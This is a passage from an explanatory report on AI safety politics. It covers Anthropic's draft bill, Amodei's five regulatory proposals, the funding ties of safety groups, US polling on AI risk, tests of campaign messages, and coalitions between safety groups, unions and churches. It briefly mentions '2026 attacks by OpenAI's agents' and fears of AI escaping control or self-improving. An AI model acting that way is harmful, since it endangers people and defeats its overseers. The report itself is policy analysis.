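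Andreessen's part in this is consistent with what he says, since state laws might hurt his firm's start-ups. Meta's part is harder to reconcile with the theory that such laws protect the largest companies. Brockman's position is the most puzzling, because he was a major donor to the committee fighting state AI laws, yet according to VandeHei and Allen, he and Sam Altman published a memo on 30 November 2026 calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. He could consistently want strict federal rules and no state ones, but opposing state laws before Congress has passed anything results in fewer rules for now.

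Anthropic's $20 million shows that it will spend money to support regulation, but not whether its motive is fear of AI or hope of an advantage. To judge the motive, one has to look at the rules it proposes.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had just circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

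Anthropic had meanwhile written a bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court first. Independent evaluators would have checked the companies' models and practices. The companies could have paid the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the damage and casualty figures match California's.

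The loudest critics were AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Karpf makes a very similar point about Arthur Andersen.

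The draft would also have overridden the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, while leaving child-safety laws in place. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress. Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

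Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company would rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his explanation that the draft turned Anthropic's existing framework, which Amodei had written about in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, into legislative language. Cimino added that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, because a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept, and he thought this bill was unacceptable.

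The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic tries to shape rules in its own interest. But it does not fit Sacks's theory, because cheap audits and self-certified evaluators would have helped small developers too. Anthropic seems to have wanted protection from the government. It had good reason to want a judge involved after how Pete Hegseth and the Commerce Department had treated it earlier in the year.

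That reason does not explain the whole draft. The court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. This provision, like the requirement for scrubbers on clean coal, is difficult to explain by the bill's stated purpose.

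### Amodei's five proposals

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline for frontier AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives most of the details:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
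- **Mandatory tests.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block releases, training runs and internal use, through a defined process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A limit on self-improvement.** A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build the next one.
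- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The proposals for licensed testers and a power to block internal training go well beyond the October draft and meet two of the main objections to it. But they are only an outline, and they come from the same company that wrote the draft. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first.

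Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Many libertarians would insist on a single national standard. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londoño argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because rules that differ between states are costly and confusing. This is the fixed-cost argument again, and it is fair, because a small firm would find fifty sets of rules harder to follow than Google would.

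Sacks objects to the cost of assessments and tests, but the fifth proposal seems more open to abuse. Economists call competitors who agree to produce less a cartel, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could work the same way. A legal limit on how fast each company could improve would keep the leading company in front, whereas a ceiling that nobody could cross until safety research had advanced enough would give the others a chance to catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something like the ceiling. He suggests that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not capture what a model learns in the later stages. Anthropic is among the leaders, so a ceiling would probably disadvantage it more than a limit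 on speed.

Amodei's plans for China also deserve suspicion. He wants export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both would make it harder for a careless developer to catch up. They would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, so someone who shares none of Amodei's fears about AI could support them for commercial reasons.

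Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it calls for regulation. He could weaken the accusation by backing rules that would hurt his company, such as a ceiling that let competitors catch up or fines that rose with revenue.

### Who pays for the AI safety field

Critics are also suspicious of the field's funders. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

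In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had been funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the fellows would focus lawmakers on distant catastrophes and steer them towards licensing rules that favoured companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

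Congress gives its members little money for experts, so since the 1970s they have relied on outside organisations to pay for scientific advisers. In December 2023 Politico reported on another group of congressional AI fellows, whose funders included Google and Microsoft. Legislators should know who pays the people who draft their hearing questions. But to show that the Horizon fellows captured policy, one would have to find offices that supported bills they would otherwise have opposed. The laws that did pass give little sign that one faction controls policy. Three years after the report, Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models, and no state requires a licence to train one.

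The personal ties between funders and AI companies are closer than the institutional ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board when the foundation made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. The foundation disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

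Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. He later moved shares reportedly worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from them. That deals with his personal conflict of interest but leaves an institutional one. If the money goes to his usual causes, safety groups will have more to spend when Anthropic does well. The same is true of gifts from Jaan Tallinn and from Anthropic's newly rich employees.

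Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes most of these laws, describes another kind of conflict of interest in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. People who persuade lawmakers to regulate AI can then sell help with compliance, and he says a prominent backer of SB 1047 was in that position. He seems to mean Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. After critics complained, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake. Ng prefers to argue about a policy's effects, because people's motives are hard to guess.

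These ties are a good reason to want disclosure, and to be wary when a safety group praises Anthropic. They do not show that the group's research is wrong or that its donors chose its conclusions. The October draft was a small test of whether donors have that kind of influence. Hashim attacked it in Transformer, whose publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from Open Philanthropy. That attack would be unexpected if the funding network protected Anthropic.

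If these financial ties have distorted what the AI safety field asks for, they have probably made its demands too mild, which is not the bias Andreessen and Sacks have in mind. Anthropic's shareholders would lose a great deal from a ban on superintelligence or from the Sanders-Casar bill, so funders who own Anthropic shares, or expect gifts from people who do, have a financial reason to prefer audits and disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, got most of its money from the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, whose fortune did not come from an AI company.

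## Which messages about AI risk persuade the public?

The activists, executives and donors who argue about AI risk are not typical of the public. Few voters have read a bill on frontier models, but most are worried about AI and want the government to do more about it.

### What voters think

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 9 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 among adults aged 30 and over, but it has kept rising among those under 30, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026.

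That question does not mention catastrophe. When pollsters do ask about extinction, the answers depend heavily on the wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Jacob Coxon's resignation between the two polls may explain some of the gap, but most of it is probably due to the questions, since people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire.

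Few people rank AI among their top worries. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

### Is it a partisan issue?

Few Republicans or Democrats are unconcerned about AI. In the March 2026 edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 20 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats said they were "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all". Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put concern in the two parties one point apart in June 2025. A study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern.

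The parties differ more in how strongly they feel. The table also uses figures from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 80% | 78% |
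| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 42% | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Liberals and conservatives have only recently diverged in their concern about extinction. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was still 44 percent among conservatives. The gap may well widen, because voters often follow politicians on their own side, and President Trump opposes a slowdown while Bernie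 Sanders wants a ban.

Concern about AI in general therefore doesn't divide the public by party, though doubt about the extinction warning is becoming more typical of the right. Some critics thus disagree with their natural audiences. Left-wing magazines dismissed the warning as hype while liberals were growing more worried, and some libertarians oppose most AI regulation although 58 percent of Republicans want more of it.

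Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), a third of voters thought both parties inadequate on AI, and another 24 percent saw little difference between them. People also doubt that the government can do what they want it to. According to Pew figures reported by The Next Web (2026), 67 percent of Americans have little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats are now the more sceptical party.

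Democrats and Republicans disagree most sharply about whether to work with other countries on AI regulation, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants a treaty. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

### Data centres

Gallup asked in March whether people would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent were opposed, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear power plant. The Annenberg survey found lower opposition, at 61 percent, but respondents could also say they neither supported nor opposed data centres, and a quarter did. An August poll for Heatmap Pro, cited by TechRadar (2026),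 found 75 percent opposed.

People oppose data centres more because of their resource use and local effects than out of fear of superintelligence. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned the local quality of life. General worries about AI came well down the list. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI and its regulation hardly changed. People who used AI often were much less pessimistic than non-users about its effect on the country, but they were almost as opposed to having a data centre nearby.

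Campaigners who want to slow AI down may still welcome these voters as allies. But an AI company could win many of them over by paying for its own power station and using less water, neither of which would reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

People who work on AI expect far more from it than the public does. In surveys conducted in August 2026 and published in October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. To be persuaded by a warning about superintelligence, most voters would therefore first have to accept a forecast they do not share, and then decide that such a system would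 be dangerous.

Since 2023, when the Center for AI Safety put "extinction" into its one-sentence statement, some people in the field have looked for wording that is easier to accept. AI companies have softened their language too, partly for commercial reasons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) makes the most detailed case for talking about harms closer to people's everyday lives. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to interest the public in AI risk. They wrote the paper with Jai Bhambra of Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four accept that AI might cause extinction and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they doubt that such warnings will move many other people.

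In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes and all similar in length. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give every message a high score.

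| Theme | How its messages did |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, but stronger among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Mental health | Low, mainly because of one unpopular message |
| Inequality | Low overall, but popular with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

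The summary of the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, however, the theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a teenager becoming too attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Google searches fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even during the Bletchley Park summit, while searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025 after news of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

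These explanations are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the same mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced both public opinion and policy. They argue that it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities. If that is right, the extinction message could become more persuasive as people see real AI systems do alarming things. The test predates the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents, so its results may already be out of date.

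### What a message test can show

Because 1,063 people made 15 choices each, chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between messages. But three existential messages are a small sample of everything one could say about extinction, and a single unpopular message can lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, people strongly disliked the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," while the other two averaged about zero. The existential messages may have done badly for a similar reason, although that seems less likely given how consistently the theme did badly across groups.

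The scores are also relative, so some message had to come last even if all 18 would have made people more willing to act, or none would have. The study had no control group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages had any effect. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included one, and their headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it.

The test also didn't require anyone to sign a petition or call a politician, and people are poor judges of what would make them do so. In the focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely thought of their own job as a political matter and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore come first in the test but mostly lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

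A better experiment would randomly assign voters in the same districts to receive different messages or no message, then count how many in each group wrote to their representatives over the next few months. It could also vary who delivers the message. Voters may respond differently to a warning about extinction from a local nurse than from an AI executive, especially since 74 percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

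Wording about human control is also worth testing, because it avoids both the word "extinction" and the subject of death. In a September survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about as many wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers. A message about control might therefore do as well as one about jobs. But this was a rating question, so people could call everything important. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 percent about autonomous agents doing it.

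Individual voters often start from concerns about their own lives. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a lorry driver in rural Minnesota, who said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving lorries running up and down the interstate day and night, and didn't need a campaigner to explain exponential growth to be concerned.

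### The case for saying it plainly

Yudkowsky and Soares have taken the opposite approach, stating their message bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued that year that people who work on AI policy should say what they really believe, and that listeners respond much better to a speaker who does not seem ashamed of the claim.

One reason for this approach is honesty. If an advocate worries mainly about extinction but campaigns only about chatbots and children, voters get a false impression of why the advocate wants a law. They may feel tricked when they find out, and opponents will want to tell them. Critics like David Sacks already suspect AI safety groups of having a hidden agenda, and a campaign that hid its main reason would confirm that suspicion.

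The other reason is that people choose remedies to fit the problem they have heard about. People worried about jobs will reasonably ask for retraining, severance pay or a tax on automation, and people worried about children will ask for age limits. A company could comply with all of these and still train a system that nobody can control. It is hard to see how a campaign about unemployment would lead to a ban on superintelligence, or why voters should accept the drawbacks of such a ban if nobody tells them what it is meant to prevent.

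Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their strategy could end in age restrictions or symbolic bans, so they want campaigners to connect each nearby harm openly to the need for wider rules. Testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection could all begin as responses to a teenager's suicide and later help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this strategy with environmentalism, which joined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one political cause. The comparison is encouraging for audits and tests, but less so for an international limit on the most capable models, because few people would demand one over what a chatbot said to a child.

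Polls give the plain speakers some support, since strong remedies do not seem to put voters off. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it, though most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. But agreeing with a pollster is easy, and these voters may not care enough to pressure Congress.

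Nobody seems to have published a proper test of Yudkowsky and Soares's slogan, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." Trippenbach and colleagues expect it to catch people's attention and then fail because it reminds them of death, but they report no result for it. The book of the same name sold well, which shows that some people want to read a blunt warning, but its buyers are not a random sample of the public.

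Honest advocates can also use different slogans. Yudkowsky can say "everyone dies" because he believes it, but Evan Hubinger would misrepresent his own view if he said it, since he puts the chance at somewhat more than 10 percent. Hubinger could honestly say that humanity will probably survive but that the risk is still far too high. That is harder to fit in a slogan, but it is closer to what many people in the field think. Someone who cares about both jobs and extinction can also honestly begin with jobs, as long as they don't hide their concern about extinction.

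Talking about immediate harms seems to get a stranger's attention better than talking about extinction, but the only evidence so far is one test by campaigners. Advocates of a ban have to talk about extinction anyway, because the ban makes little sense without that risk.

### Rhetoric and violence

A 20-year-old Texan is charged with the April 2026 petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit its glass doors with a chair. According to Gizmodo, police said the anti-AI document he was carrying suggested that he was worried about existential threats. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's home and then released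 them. Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would discourage further attacks.

If the police are right about the document, fear of extinction was at least part of the motive. The objection to alarming language is therefore serious, even when it comes from OpenAI, which would benefit if its critics used milder language. Someone who is certain that a few executives are about to kill his family may conclude that almost anything is justified.

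Campaign groups reject violence. PauseAI tells its protesters to stay peaceful. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with the group. Violence also wouldn't achieve what the campaigners want. OpenAI would carry on without Altman, and its competitors would keep going even if OpenAI closed. The public would also have a good reason to stop listening to anyone who shared the attacker's fears.

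Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction very rarely leads to violence. If 27 percent of registered voters believe this, that is more than 40 million Americans, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. A single attacker can still do harm, but many warnings that people ought to hear, about wars, epidemics or abuses by powerful companies, carry the same risk. We don't usually expect people to keep quiet about a real danger because a stranger might react criminally.

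Talking about near-term harms instead would not remove the problem either. The case the suspect reportedly cited as a model concerned a health insurer, not human extinction. People who lose their livelihoods can also turn violent, and AI executives have told the public for years that millions of jobs will disappear.

How advocates describe the danger probably matters more than whether they mention extinction. If they say that disaster is certain and that politics has failed, they leave a desperate listener with no lawful way to help. They give that listener a better option when they state an honest probability and name a bill to support or a representative to call.

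## What alliances has the AI safety field made with its critics?

AI safety groups have money and technical experts, but few members who will call a governor's office. Unions, churches and women's groups do have such members, and have campaigned with AI safety groups several times since 2024. Many of these allies give little thought to superintelligence, and a few had previously dismissed warnings about it.

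### Actors and women's groups in California

The first big alliance formed around SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode sponsored the bill with Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for cash payments to the poor and against corporate concentration.

While Newsom was deciding, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which supports women running for office, sent him letters in favour of the bill. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) first published the letters. More than 120 actors and producers, including J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, also wrote to him, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

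SAG-AFTRA had little left to gain for its own members. Newsom had just signed two bills restricting digital replicas of performers, which the union had pushed for, at its headquarters. The actors thanked him for those but wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone", The Verge reported.

Other unions joined too. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, which includes service workers, ironworkers and California's union federation, as well as more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. The sponsors said that over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September. The bill addressed disasters that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and supporters could want companies to test for those without believing in extinction or having any opinion on superintelligence.

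The actors' union got the two narrow bills that protected its members but lost the broad one. SB 53 became law a year later. The alliance may have helped by showing that voters outside the technology industry cared, but a better explanation is probably that Senator Wiener had removed the parts that companies disliked most.

### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause threatened laws on deepfakes and child safety as well as laws on frontier models, so almost everyone who wanted any AI law had a shared reason to oppose it.

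The consumer group Public Citizen counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups against the moratorium on state AI enforcement. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* adds 17 Republican governors. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both work on AI safety, also campaigned against the moratorium.

Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, almost saved it by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws that protect children online or stop people from copying an artist's voice. According to *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*, a report from The Verge, Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis then led a day of furious protest from the populist right. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted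 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was, since even Cruz voted for removal once his compromise with Blackburn had collapsed. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports his claim that the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had kept to it. If he was right, the outcome depended on one senator, and Trump supporters, rather than AI safety researchers, probably did the most to change her mind.

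The dispute over state AI laws continued after the victory. Trump issued an executive order against them that December, and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would override state laws on frontier models for three years.

### From a statement to a declaration

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, was the first attempt to unite left and right behind the AI safety field's main demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public are ready to lift it. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* lists signatories as different as Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also lists five Nobel laureates.

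The signatories could sign for quite different reasons, because the statement mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity before extinction. There was even some doubt about what they had signed. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* quotes Stuart Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

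According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI superintelligence* (2025), Silicon Valley ignored the institute's 2023 call for a pause. No leading company stopped after this statement either. The Sanders-Casar bill brought the idea to Congress eleven months later, but it would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the statement would allow it under certain conditions.

On 26 January 2026 the institute gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans for a three-day meeting. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders sitting next to union officials, none of whom had known who else was coming. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had supported its previous set of principles, from 2017, but Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, had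 since noticed that companies dominate any discussion they join.

The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. At least 94 percent of those present approved each one. The declaration repeats the demand about superintelligence and adds many others, including legal liability for developers, criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, labels on AI-generated content, and tests of whether chatbots make users more suicidal.

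The signatories included PauseAI, the head of MIRI, the actors' and teachers' unions, and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. They also included Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, who has criticised AI safety groups from the left, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who argued in 2023 that the corporations controlling AI were the real danger.

But DAIR and the AI Now Institute are not among the organisations listed in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The Future of Life Institute also had to correct its claim that the AFL-CIO had signed; the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The alliance has mostly attracted organisations that represent workers, parents or religious believers, and far fewer of the researchers who made the case against the AI safety field. Dan Kagan-Kans saw a similar division on the left, writing in Transformer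 that its politicians took AI more seriously than its intellectuals. New York assemblyman Alex Bores told him that constituents kept raising the subject.

### The workers' letter

That spring, more than 40 organisations sent Congress a letter about AI at work. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the service workers' union, the Writers Guild of America West and civil-rights groups among them. They asked Congress to protect workers from discrimination, surveillance and economic insecurity, and to make any federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could pass stronger protections.

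Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter, though it does not mention extinction or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute signed on 7 May, after Congress had received the letter. Data & Society also signed. Three years earlier, it had endorsed DAIR's attack on the institute's pause letter.

Congress has not passed the law the signatories asked for, and signing an existing letter is about the easiest way for one organisation to help another. But in earlier campaigns the AI safety groups had mostly asked unions to support rules on dangerous models, and this time they supported the unions' own demands.

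### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Bernie Sanders spoke, followed by Bannon. Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Curi had reported the day before that Coxon would also take part.

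Sanders and Bannon agreed about the power of AI companies but not about what to do. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that they also disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted legislation, but Bannon preferred an order from the president because he thought legislation would take too long.

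The Pro-Human AI Coalition is one of two campaigns that came out of the same circle. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, and its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. The coalition aims to coordinate AI policy, build "safe, open, and fair" AI systems and work with countries other than the United States and China.

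The second campaign was a national walkout to "freeze AI" on 20 October. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil-rights leaders and unions, organised rallies in 50 cities and on campuses. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement, along with Evitable and Stop the AI Race, which worry about superintelligence. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) counted about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Jeremy Ornstein, who led them, is listed on the March declaration under the Center for AI Safety.

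### What holds the alliances together

Groups unite most easily against a shared opponent. Those that fought the proposed federal ban on state AI laws did not have to agree on which laws states should pass, only that Congress should not stop them. But such an alliance can only block proposals, so its members have nothing left to do together once the proposal they oppose fails.

Shared demands are more useful because they can become laws. Suppose a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide, an actor finds a copy of his voice in an advertisement, and a researcher fears that an AI will escape from a laboratory. All three might want developers to be liable in court, without accepting one another's reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized" and thinks that much of law depends on them. People can also support disclosure for different reasons. The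 same is true of slowing development, up to a point. A union may be satisfied once workers have had time to adjust, whereas someone who fears loss of control wants to wait until researchers know how to prevent it.

The 33 principles are weaker than this because their supporters often agree on a principle and leave the details for later. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some of the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Companies would fight those provisions hardest, and a coalition that has never argued about the details may break up when a legislator asks for them.

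Shared beliefs are rarer but becoming more common. Sanders, Bannon and Randi Weingarten of the AFT, the teachers' union, have all warned that AI could have catastrophic results. Weingarten gave a more practical reason for joining. She told Nguyen that the AFT could perhaps have pressed legislators about child safety by itself, but that it could exert only so much pressure. She said legislators would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some of her political opponents wanted the same thing.

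### Where they break

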